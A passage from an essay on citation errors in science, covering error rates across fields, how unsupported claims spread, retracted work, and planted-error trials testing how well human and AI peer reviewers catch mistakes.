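The adjustment probably goes too far. Dividing by all the statements is correct only if the raters read them all and counted every error. Of the ten studies that Mogull adjusted, one judged only the first statement that cited each source, and several recorded only the worst error per source. In the example above, such a study would count two errors, and dividing by 16 would give 12.5% when the true rate is 19%. Recording only the worst error therefore makes the 14.5% too low, whereas Mogull thinks it makes the figure slightly too high. Mogull would be right if the denominator were still the number of references rather than the number of statements.

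The 2025 data suggest the same. The average error rate was 12.7% in the 22 studies with an estimated denominator and 21.5% in the 24 studies without one. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 to undo the adjustment gives about 20%, which removes most of the gap. Baethge and Jergas call their method conservative and think their figures are more likely too low than too high. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, but the true rate in medicine is probably nearer one in five than one in six.

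### Other fields, other judges

Citation errors seem about as common in psychology as in medicine. In *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*, Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024) checked 3,347 claims from 89 articles in eight leading journals and found that 9.5% completely mischaracterized the earlier research and another 9.3% left out an important nuance. According to *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025), 7% of the citations in the American Psychological Association's court briefs misrepresented the research and 20% omitted key qualifiers.

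Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, found a higher total error rate, 25% of 250 citations. Times Higher Education reports that the sample was drawn equally from five prestigious journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, which is another reason not to rely on a journal's prestige. A similar study of five leading history journals found that 24% of citations did not support the claim, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*. Smith and Cumberledge worked on both studies, so the results may be close partly because both studies judged citations equally strictly.

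All these studies rely on outsiders to judge what a source says. For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) asked the people who wrote the sources. They sent each author one real passage that cited their work, drawn from open-access journals and excluding self-citations. Of the 2,648 authors who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. In answer to another question, 6.5% said their article was unrelated to the statement and 1.6% said it contradicted it. The total of 8.1% is almost the same as the share of major errors in medicine. Only about 2% of the invited authors replied, but Wakeling and colleagues think this was mainly because spam filters blocked the emails. If so, the low response rate should have skewed the sample less than if those authors had chosen not to reply.

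Error rates in this survey ranged from 13% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20% in engineering, but the differences could be due to chance. Wakeling and colleagues suspect that earlier studies disagreed because their raters applied different standards, not because some fields cite more carelessly. The survey is a weak test of that, because four fifths of the respondents worked in health or life sciences and only 156 in the social sciences and humanities. But it does show how much standards vary, since 44% of the respondents who thought a citation oversimplified their work still considered it appropriate.

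Two studies of highly cited biomedical papers show more clearly how much the measured error rate can depend on what counts as an error. According to Wakeling and colleagues, Pavlovic and colleagues examined 7,438 citations of 27 papers, consulted the papers' first authors about possible errors, and found an error rate of 9.2%. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, examined 3,063 citations of 100 papers and found errors in 39.2%. Their raters were life-science students, and they used a broader definition of error. It included, for example, citations in a cluster such as "[2–5]" where a reader cannot tell what each source is meant to support. The cited papers and the sampling also differed, but the difference in definitions probably explains part of the fourfold gap.

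*Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025), a review of more than 1,400 papers, reports a miscitation rate of 44.8%. That is nearly three times the medical average, but for the same reason it doesn't show that the review's field is nearly three times as careless. The share of serious errors varies much less, from 8% to 10% across medicine, psychology and the survey of cited authors.

### Scoring citations by machine

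Because reading sources takes a long time, most of these studies cover a few hundred citations. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) used software to score about 13 million. The software picked out background statements that ended in a single reference and compared each one with the sentences in the cited paper that reported results or conclusions. It rated each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (the same claim) and kept each citation's highest rating. Most citations scored around 3.5.

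A low score does not necessarily mean that a citation is wrong, so the share of pairs below any cut-off is not an error rate. In one low-scoring pair, the citing paper mentions that brain scans of the same person vary with diet or time of day, while the best match in the source is about differences between scanners. The source may well discuss diet in a passage that the software did not classify as a result. A careful summary of a whole paper could also score lower than a sentence copied from its abstract.

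The scores are more useful for comparisons. Citations matched the source more closely when the cited paper was recent, free to read, or in the citing authors' own field, and less closely when the first author was more senior, as measured by h-index, a count of well-cited papers. Cobb and colleagues, who judged their claims by hand, found no such link with seniority, so the seniority result needs confirmation.

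*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,453 citations to test whether language models can recognize nine kinds of error, such as applying a finding about Twitter to all social media. About 65% of the citations are wrong, but only because researchers deliberately distorted correct ones, so the figure is not an estimate of how often citations are wrong in practice.

### What an error rate reveals about reading

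It is tempting to treat quotation errors as a count of unread sources. But the overall error rate depends on three quantities: the share of citations whose source the author never opened (u), the error rate among those (a), and the error rate among citations whose source the author did open (b):

error rate = u × a + (1 − u) × b

An error rate of about one in six is compatible both with the heavy copying that Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred from misprints and with authors opening most of what they cite. If most published descriptions of a source are right, most authors who copy one will be right too. For example, if authors leave 80% of sources unopened and get 20% of those wrong, but only 5% of the ones they open, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. If they leave only 20% unopened, and get 25% of those and 15% of the others wrong, the overall rate is also 0.2 × 25% + 0.8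 × 15% = 17%.

Some individual errors are better evidence that the source was not read. Wakeling and colleagues describe a study by Stang and colleagues of how papers cited a commentary that criticized a scale for rating the quality of medical studies. Of the indirect quotations of the commentary, 98% presented it as support for using the scale. Stang and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of those who cited the commentary had not read it, and it is hard to think of another explanation. But most errors are less blatant, and an outsider can usually only guess whether the source was read. For example, a respondent in the survey by Wakeling and colleagues guessed that the citing authors had seen only the word "transporter" in a title.

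Careful readers make mistakes too. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* proposes that even motivated authors mix up which paper a finding came from, remember the gist of a paper but not its details, or trust a claim because they have seen it so often. Baethge and Jergas add that references can end up attached to the wrong sentences when authors revise a manuscript. Even specialists in citation accuracy make errors. Sarol and colleagues write that, according to the 2015 review, 25.4% of medical articles contained a quotation error. The review's figure was for references, and at that rate almost every article with a normal reference list would contain an error. The mistake doesn't show whether they relied on memory, skimmed the review or read it closely.

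Reading the source still seems to matter. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 83% of cited authors found the citation appropriate when it concerned a central element of their article, but only 39% did when it concerned a background element. Cited authors also complained of oversimplification more often when the citing paper used their work as background (27%) than when it borrowed a method or data (15%). People who borrow a method have to understand it. Sources added late, which citing authors knew less well in the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, also tend to be cited for background statements. The better scores for free-to-read papers are consistent with this too, although such papers may differ in other ways.

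The error rate is useful to someone relying on a published claim, however the errors arose. Nearly all these studies sampled published work, so the errors they found had already got past the authors, and usually past reviewers and editors too. The number of other errors those people removed before publication is unknown.

After publication, the cited author is best placed to notice an error. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 46.4% of respondents had come across an inappropriate citation of their work and done nothing, while 11.3% had taken some action, usually by writing to the citing authors. Cited authors lose little by doing nothing, since even a mistaken citation adds to their citation count. Several who asked for a correction said the authors or editors had ignored them.

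## How an unchecked claim spreads

If nobody corrects an error, later authors can copy it. Suppose a trial finds that a drug relieved pain in hospital patients for a week. A review describes the trial but omits the duration. A second author reads only the review, writes that the drug relieves pain, and cites the trial by copying its entry from the review's reference list. A third author finds the claim in both papers and cites both. The three papers and the trial now seem to agree, but all the evidence comes from one week of treatment in one group of patients. Because the second author cited the trial, readers also have no reason to check the review, where the duration was lost.

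Changes like this occur in ordinary literature. Data collection for *Stepwise surgical management of rectal foreign bodies* revealed that four publications had misquoted the field's most cited analysis of when removing an object without an operation fails. The analysis had found no significant link between failure and factors such as the object's size, but the four publications listed such factors as predictors of failure. One of them also misreported a 10 cm object size as a distance inside the body. Three other publications quoted the analysis correctly.

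Even a modest error rate adds up when each author relies on the previous retelling of a claim. About 8% of citations in medicine contain a major error. If each retelling had the same 8% chance of introducing one, the chance of at least one major error would be 34% after five retellings (1 − 0.92⁵) and 57% after ten. The 8% comes from citations of all kinds, so the rate for retellings could be higher or lower.

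Repetition also makes a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a paper is three times as likely to report a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. Ten papers that each tested the claim independently would multiply the odds in its favour by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, but ten papers that all repeat the result of one test should multiply them by only 3. A reader who doesn't open the sources can't tell which case applies.

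### Evidence that nobody cited

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the spread of one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed whether the protein or its precursors are abnormally present in these patients' muscle. He recorded the 675 citations these papers gave for their statements on the question. A colleague checked his work for 17% of the papers.

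Only ten of the papers contained experimental data on the question. Four supported the claim, but all four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Of the 214 citations to the ten papers, 94% went to the four that supported the claim.

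Rivalry between laboratories does not explain this, because two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones. Its researchers never cited one of those two papers again, although they cited other experimental papers about the protein 104 times.

Such omissions can happen without bad faith. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives an example from its author's own talks on the genetics of language disorders. The author regularly cited three twin studies with similar results, but for a year or two left out a fourth that had found something very different, despite knowing the study well and having worked with the people who did it. The author noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review.

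An author who opened all four supportive myositis papers would have found that they supported the claim. Checking the sources on a reference list cannot reveal a source that is missing from it, so the author would have had to search the literature again to find the other six papers.

Some of the distortions Greenberg found would have been visible to anyone who opened the source. One experimental paper reported no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Other papers presented a hypothesis as fact. One stated that deposits of the protein appear before other damage to the muscle, but the paper it cited had said only that they "may represent early changes". Greenberg found 37 citations for statements about this order of events, and nine of them were to papers that did not discuss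 it.

Much of the spread happened through review articles. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Suppose two reviews cite the same experiment, the second review also cites the first, and five later papers cite both reviews. Each later paper can then be traced to the experiment through the first review, through the second, or through the second and then the first, which gives the five papers fifteen paths to one experiment. In the myositis literature, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553, compared with 28 for the contrary view. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths.

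The comparison shows how a few reviews can determine which experiments later authors hear about. Greenberg thinks many authors may not have known about the contrary data, because no review mentioned it. The number of paths doesn't measure how strongly anyone believed the claim, since paths multiply quickly in any literature whose papers cite one another.

The same habits appeared in grant applications. Greenberg requested 27 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and received nine. Eight of the nine left out contrary evidence or presented invented facts. One proposal justified its plan by stating that the protein builds up early in the disease, but of the two papers it cited, one had offered this as a hypothesis and the other had called it likely.

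Greenberg did not test whether the claim about β amyloid is true. He points out that null results may attract few citations for the innocent reason that their authors have little more to say about them. But this would not explain why eight of the nine proposals had such problems.

### A qualification that dropped out

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic, and found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals. The letter gave no information about how long patients took the drugs or what happened to them after they went home.

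*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) examined how later articles used that letter. The researchers found 608 articles that had cited it up to March 2017, and two reviewers independently judged how each one described it. Of these, 439 (72%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. For comparison, 11 other letters printed in the same journal at about the same time had a median of 11 citations.

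Most of these authors repeated the letter's finding without the words that limited it, so it seemed to apply to people taking opioids for months or years for chronic pain. Citations of the letter rose noticeably after 1995, when the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market.

The letter takes less than a minute to read, and its first sentence says that the patients were in hospital, so any author who opened it could have seen the problem. The count doesn't separate those of the 491 who never opened it from those who read it but thought the hospital setting unimportant.

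Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by making doctors less worried about addiction. This is plausible, but their data cover articles, not prescriptions. Doctors also heard the same message from other sources. In 2007 the manufacturer of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

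### An error about an error

Unlike the opioid claim, which began with a real study, a popular story about spinach seems to have started with a guess. According to the story, a 19th-century chemist misplaced a decimal point and overstated the iron in spinach tenfold, and nobody noticed until German chemists remeasured it in the 1930s. People often tell this story as a warning about careless science.

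The criminologist Mike Sutton wanted to use the spinach story in an article about the effect of bad data on policy. He looked for the original sources so that he could cite them, but found none, as he recounts in *Spinach, Iron and Popeye* (2010). The Scholarly Kitchen (2014) notes that the names of the German scientists change from one version to the next, and that the citations lead to no study from the 1930s that corrected an earlier one.

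Rekdal (2014), in *Academic urban legends*, reconstructs how the story probably began. In the 1970s the food scientist Arnold Bender wrote that there "appears to have been" a misplaced decimal point. In 1981 T. J. Hamblin stated this as a fact in the *British Medical Journal* and dated the mistake to the 1890s, without a reference. A year later Bender also stated it as a fact without a reference, but dated the mistake two decades earlier. Rekdal cannot prove that Hamblin got the story from Bender, but he found no sign that anyone ever made the error. He thinks some academics no longer cite any source for the story because there are so many apparently independent accounts of it.

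Early figures for iron in spinach were too high, but Sutton attributes this to other causes, such as contaminated samples or confusion between fresh and dried leaves. *The wrong old narrative* later reported a real decimal error in a 1939 *Science* paper on the iron in dried peas and beans, and proposed that Bender had confused this error with the spinach figures. That would explain the story, though it is hard to see how anyone could confirm it.

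An author who cites Hamblin for the decimal error and opens his article to check will find that claim there. A quotation-error study would probably count the citation as correct, or at worst as a secondary citation. Only someone who also looks for Hamblin's own source will find the fault. Such claims are therefore more durable than ordinary misquotations, because they pass the check that careful authors usually make.

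A similar case in ecology involves an estimate of the share of the Earth's land that lichens cover. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced the figure to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for it. They found 76 academic articles that repeated the figure, and other papers had cited those articles 4,125 times in total. Some of the articles had changed the number or what it referred to.

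### Following copies by their mistakes

Shared mistakes in a quotation can reveal copying, as the misprints in the physics references did. In *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, Hoerman and Nowicke (1995) used this method on a passage from *The Revolt of the Masses* by the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. The sociologist Jonathan Cole had quoted it in 1969 as stating the view that great scientists build on the small discoveries of average ones. Cole, later joined by Stephen Cole, tested this "Ortega hypothesis" by studying citations, and rejected it.

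Cole's version of the passage differs from the book in three ways: it uses the American spelling of "civilization", has "of" instead of "in" near the end, and leaves out several sentences without marking the gap. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that repeated the quotation, and six of them had all three changes. An American author working from the book might well change the spelling, but would be very unlikely to leave out the same sentences without marking the gap.

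In the missing sentences, Ortega describes much scientific work as mechanical and says that almost anyone could do it. He regarded the modern specialist as a "learned ignoramus" and a prime example of the mass man whose rise he deplored. He did not divide scientists into great and average ones. Of 26 papers that used the term "Ortega hypothesis", none corrected the Coles' reading. Nearly all of these papers were about citation analysis, so their authors had more reason than most to think about what a citation means.

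Later authors added further errors. In a 1986 paper, W. E. Snizek called the book *The Revolution of the Masses*, and Nederhof and Van Raan repeated this title in two papers. The second paper cites neither Snizek nor the Coles for the hypothesis, so its readers would naturally assume that Nederhof and Van Raan had taken the idea from Ortega.

Hoerman and Nowicke are cautious about how much the copied errors prove. One citing author, Oromaner, reproduced the passage correctly, evidently from the book, but did not question the Coles' interpretation. Eugene Garfield, the founder of the main citation index, gave the right page numbers and chapter title in one article, so he had almost certainly seen the book, but he gave the Coles' wrong page numbers in a later article. So an author who has read a book may still copy a faulty reference to it or repeat someone else's misreading of it.

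Identical mistakes can also spread without anyone copying from another paper. Harzing examined the 398 papers in the database Web of Science that cited the article by Van der Geer and two others, which the publisher Elsevier had invented as a formatting example. Nearly 90% were conference papers, most of them published in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings. Conference organizers gave authors a template with sample text to replace, and its reference list included the invented article. Some authors apparently forgot to delete it, which made it look as if they had copied a reference without checking it.

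The evidence for this explanation is good. Harzing could open 12 of the 20 most cited papers on the list, and in nine of them the invented article was the first or last entry in the references. In three of the 12, it was listed but never cited in the text. The explanation fits less well for eight others, where its number appeared beside a statement on an unrelated subject. Harzing suspects a fault in the typesetting software combined with the use of numbered references, which make a mismatch hard to see.

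This case is therefore better evidence of how well papers are proofread than of whether authors read their sources. Fewer than 0.5% of Procedia papers contained the invented reference, so most authors either deleted it or never had it in their file. But when an author left it in, nobody who handled the paper before publication removed it. Press coverage in 2017 did not stop the citations, and Harzing counted more than 500 by November 2019.

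### When the warning is public

A careful author might have had to investigate to find the problem in these cases, but other claims have already been criticized in print. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) read 613 papers that cited at least one of three articles criticizing the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being observed. One of the three critics had reanalysed data from the 1920s and 1930s factory studies that gave the effect its name, and found little or no evidence for it. Of the 613 papers, 468 treated the effect as real, 105 took no position and only 40 rejected it. In 404 cases, a paper cited the critical article as if it supported the effect.

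Letrud and Hernes point out that researchers persuaded by the critiques would probably stop mentioning the effect, so they would not be counted. The 468 papers therefore don't show that most readers of the critiques missed their point, but a newcomer to the literature would still find that papers citing the critiques mostly endorse the effect.

Retraction is a much clearer warning, since the journal announces that readers should no longer rely on the paper. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected all 7,813 papers that the medical database PubMed marked as retracted in August 2020. They found 13,252 sentences citing these papers in open-access articles published after the year of the retraction. They searched in and around each sentence for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", looked for citations of the retraction notice, and checked the results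 by hand. Only 722 of the sentences (5.4%) were in an article that acknowledged the retraction.

Some citing authors could not have known about the retraction. A paper retracted in December counts as retracted from January, but articles published that January had probably been submitted months earlier, before the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider could also have missed acknowledgments that appeared far from the citation. Neither problem is likely to account for much of the other 94.6%, since citations can continue for more than ten years after a retraction. Authors also cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles before and after retraction, which suggests that retraction made little difference to how they used the papers.

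An author who cites a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction may still have read the paper carefully. If they saved a copy before the retraction and work from that, they won't see the notice unless they go back to the journal's website. Their conclusions also may not depend on the bad result, since many of these citations appear in introductions.

Hsiao and Schneider also list earlier studies, which show that authors mention a retraction far more often when the paper is notorious.

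| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Share that mention the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in PubMed (Hsiao and Schneider's own count, by pairs of citing and cited papers) | 9,405 | 4.5% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, citations from 2011 to 2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

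Researchers who cited Wakefield's paper probably learned of its retraction from the news. Those who cited an obscure paper would have had to check whether it had been retracted, and the low figures suggest that few did.

A retracted result can also spread through articles that don't cite the retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that followed 35 articles that had described one retracted paper's methods or results after its retraction. Of the 161 other articles that cited those 35, 23 used information from the retracted paper without citing it. Looking up every reference in those 23 articles would not have led a reader directly to the retraction notice.

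Telling authors that they have relied on retracted work often achieves little. The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers are we doing enough to put discredited research to rest* (2023) reports that a team led by Avenell emailed authors who had done so. Just over half replied, and 80% of those said they were unsure what to do or did not plan to amend their papers. Some said their paper was too old, or that removing one study would not change its overall findings. The second reason may be correct in many cases, but readers cannot know that unless the authors publish the findings without that study. A year later, journals had retracted one of the papers and posted warnings about eight more, but only four of the warnings were linked directly to the paper concerned.

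### What famous cases can show

The spinach, opioid letter and β amyloid cases are well known because something went wrong. They show that an unsupported claim can spread through hundreds of papers by experts, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The other 11 letters that Leung and colleagues examined are more typical of letters to a journal, and they were cited only about 11 times each, so they were unlikely to mislead many people.

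*Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* reports that 70% of the citations of a 2020 paper by Murphy and Westmark, on folic acid in food and birth defects, were inaccurate. For 19 other papers that the same laboratory published in the same period, the figure was 12.3%, and most of those errors were secondary citations. Someone who studied only the folic acid paper would overestimate the usual error rate in citations of the laboratory's work almost sixfold.

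The bias also runs the other way. The known cases are a minimum, because many others must remain undiscovered. Tracing a claim to its origin can take weeks, and few people attempt it without a particular reason, such as Sutton's wish for a reference. *Telephone Games* describes a case that few people outside experimental psychology would have noticed. Researchers adopted a measure called the inverse efficiency score largely on the word of earlier users, and often credited it to the wrong papers.

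To estimate how often claims spread in this way, researchers would have to pick claims at random, trace each one to its origin, and count how many are sound. Hsiao and Schneider's study comes closest, because it began with every retracted paper in PubMed, including the many that never made the news.

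## What peer reviewers find when errors are planted

In a planted-error trial, researchers insert known errors into a manuscript, send it to real reviewers, and count how many of the errors each review mentions. This shows how many errors reviewers catch, which studies of published papers can't do because they count only the errors that got past reviewers. Planted-error trials are rare. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomized trials, only two of which used manuscripts with added errors.

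### The BMJ trial

One such trial, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The team took three published reports of randomized trials about ways of organizing clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. The reviewers received the journal's standard guidance and knew that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers independently counted the major errors that each review identified, and their counts agreed closely.

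On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Nearly a quarter found one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that reviewers most often found biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns participants to groups. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. The researchers warn editors not to count on reviewers to notice most major errors, particularly those about the study's context.

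Two earlier trials had similar results. Godlee and colleagues (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper, and *BMJ* reviewers found about two on average. In a trial by Baxt and colleagues (1998), reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors. Richard Smith, a former *BMJ* editor who helped run the journal's training trial, recalls in *Peer review* (2006) that nobody in the journal's studies found every error.

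The 2004 trial mainly tested whether training helps. After reviewing the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop on what editors want and how to assess a randomized trial. A second group received similar material to study alone, and a third received no training.

| Average number of the nine major errors found | No training | Study package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
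| Third paper, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

The three groups did about equally well on the first paper. On the second, trained reviewers found up to one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did, but still missed about two thirds of them. By the third paper, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The untrained group had caught up somewhat, perhaps through practice or because the third paper was easier, while the trained reviewers had not got worse.

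A longer course may do more. In *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 doctoral students taking an 18-week course in which they reviewed real *BMJ* submissions with experienced mentors. Editors who did not know which reviews came from before the course rated the later ones an average of 0.36 points higher on a five-point scale, with a median gain of 0.5. Rohmann and colleagues call this improvement editorially significant, but the average is just below the 0.4-point threshold for editorial significance that the 2004 trial set on a closely related scale. Their study also had no control group, and it measured overall review quality, so it is unclear whether the students would find more errors.

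### Reasons to doubt the low counts

A reviewer may notice more errors than the review mentions. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from the *BMJ*'s eight-error experiment recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller review. Someone who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to continue, and Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped early.

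But this can't explain all of the misses, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Among reviewers of the first paper, 30% of those who stayed in the trial and 42% of those who left after one review did not recommend rejection.

The conditions were also artificial. Real submissions to the *BMJ* are seldom this bad, and reviewers may have put more or less effort into a study than into a real review. Some searched the literature and found that the papers came from published articles. A few of these assumed the papers were good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with them and looked harder. The reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer major errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the averages for the later papers probably overstate how many errors *BMJ* reviewers in general would find.

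Reviewers may check a paper less carefully when they like its result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers each assessed one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or "no difference". Reviewers found more errors in the "no difference" version and gave the positive version higher marks for its identical methods. If the same holds for citations, reviewers will be least likely to check a source for a claim they already find convincing.

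Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial missed about 70% of the planted errors, even though these were errors of method, which reviewers are supposed to judge. People often defend peer review by saying that editors ask reviewers to judge a paper's importance and methods, not to audit it. This is a good reason not to blame reviewers for missing a bad reference, but it does not explain what they missed in the trial. Smith writes that a review that includes checking all the references is "vanishingly rare", and that the whole system works on trust.

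### What several reviewers catch together

Editors usually have more than one report. If every reviewer independently had a 29% chance of finding each error, three reviewers would together find 1 − 0.71³, or 64%, of the errors. That figure is too high, because some errors are easier to find than others and several reviewers will find the same easy ones. If 60% of reviewers found each of three easy errors and 13% found each of six hard ones, the average reviewer would still find 2.58 errors, as in the first *BMJ* paper, but a second and third reviewer would add less than in the first calculation.

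| Number of reviewers | Errors found, if all nine are equally hard | Errors found, if three are easy and six are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 (29%) | 2.6 (29%) |
| 2 | 4.4 (49%) | 4.0 (44%) |
| 3 | 5.7 (64%) | 4.9 (54%) |

On either assumption, three reviewers find about twice as many errors as one and still miss at least a third.

Human reviewers seem to notice different things. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, one human reviewer raised about 26% of the points that another raised about the same paper. This is a good reason to use several reviewers, but many of the points were suggestions or matters of judgment, so the figure does not show how many more errors a second reviewer would find.

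In two studies, combining different AI reviewers caught more planted errors than the best single one did. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. Their best system found 71.6% of the errors, and combining the results from six models raised this to 83.3%.

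The 71% for the best AI reviewers is not directly comparable with the 29% for the *BMJ*'s human reviewers. Neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues gave their papers to human reviewers, and they planted different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many were right. The human reviews that Kim and colleagues examined contained about nine criticisms each.

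Kim and colleagues compared human and AI reviewers on the same papers by rating the criticisms they made, not by planting errors. GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, against 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Newer models have come out since. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about AI reviews at a large AI conference, in which respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey measured authors' and reviewers' opinions of the reviews, not how many errors each kind missed.

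### Errors that are not on the page

A reviewer could find the *BMJ* errors by reading the manuscript closely. If reviewers read all of it, the check rate was close to 100%, and the 29% to 33% of errors they found is roughly their detection rate. But a sentence that cites a bad source may look normal, so the reviewer has to open the source, or already know what it says, to see the problem.

The *BMJ* figure probably overestimates the share of bad sources that a reviewer catches, since few reviewers say they look references up. But it may underestimate what a reviewer would detect after opening a source. Following a DOI to see whether a work exists is a simple check, while the *BMJ* reviewers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong with a whole trial. Adding reviewers also helps less when few of them check. If three reviewers each opened a random 5% of the references, together they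 would open only about 14%.

Peters and Ceci (1982) tested whether journals notice something that the manuscript itself does not reveal. As Smith recounts, they took 12 published psychology papers, gave them invented authors and institutions, made small changes to the text, and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them. Only three of the journals realized that they had already published the paper. Eight of the other nine evaluated the paper and rejected it for poor quality. Searching the literature was much slower then, and 12 papers is a small sample.

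Litvak's test suggests that AI reviewers have a similar weakness. In all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. In one case, the missing text included the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. A reviewer could notice the gap only by thinking of what a complete paper should contain.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, included misquoted sources among the 357 errors they planted in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. Some misquotations were subtle, such as a slightly altered value, and others reversed the source's conclusion. The researchers then tested 12 AI reviewing systems, including their own, Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers and compare them with the claims.

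| Planted quotation errors found | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, which had to open the sources | 47% | 53% |
| Best system that did not have to open them | 27% | 60% |

The best of the other systems was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working from detailed reviewing instructions. Its logs show that it never downloaded the cited astrophysics papers, although it could have. Not reading the sources seems to have mattered little on machine learning papers. More of the errors there could be recognized from general knowledge, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, and the models seemed to know that literature better. A human specialist may also spot a misused classic paper without opening it, but general knowledge will not help with an obscure source.

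Instructions made a large difference to how many errors the models found. Claude Code found 16% of the quotation errors in the machine learning papers when it received only a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 60% when it had the detailed instructions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models on 145 planted errors of other kinds. Telling the models to cross-check each paper's claims raised the share they found from 12% to 22%. These results give some support to the defence that reviewers miss errors because nobody asks them to look, although people may respond differently from language models.

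Even with access to the cited papers, Skepthical missed about half of the planted quotation errors. A third of those errors were deliberately subtle, so the detection rate for blatant ones should be higher. A fabricated reference should be even easier to detect by looking up the cited paper, because there is none to find.

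## Fabricated references as a test of scientific publishing

When authors leave a reference fabricated by AI in a manuscript, they unintentionally run a planted-error trial. The people who handle the manuscript don't know about the error, and searching for the title would usually expose it within minutes. If the reference is still there when the paper is published, every co-author, reviewer, editor and copy editor either didn't look it up or did and let it pass.

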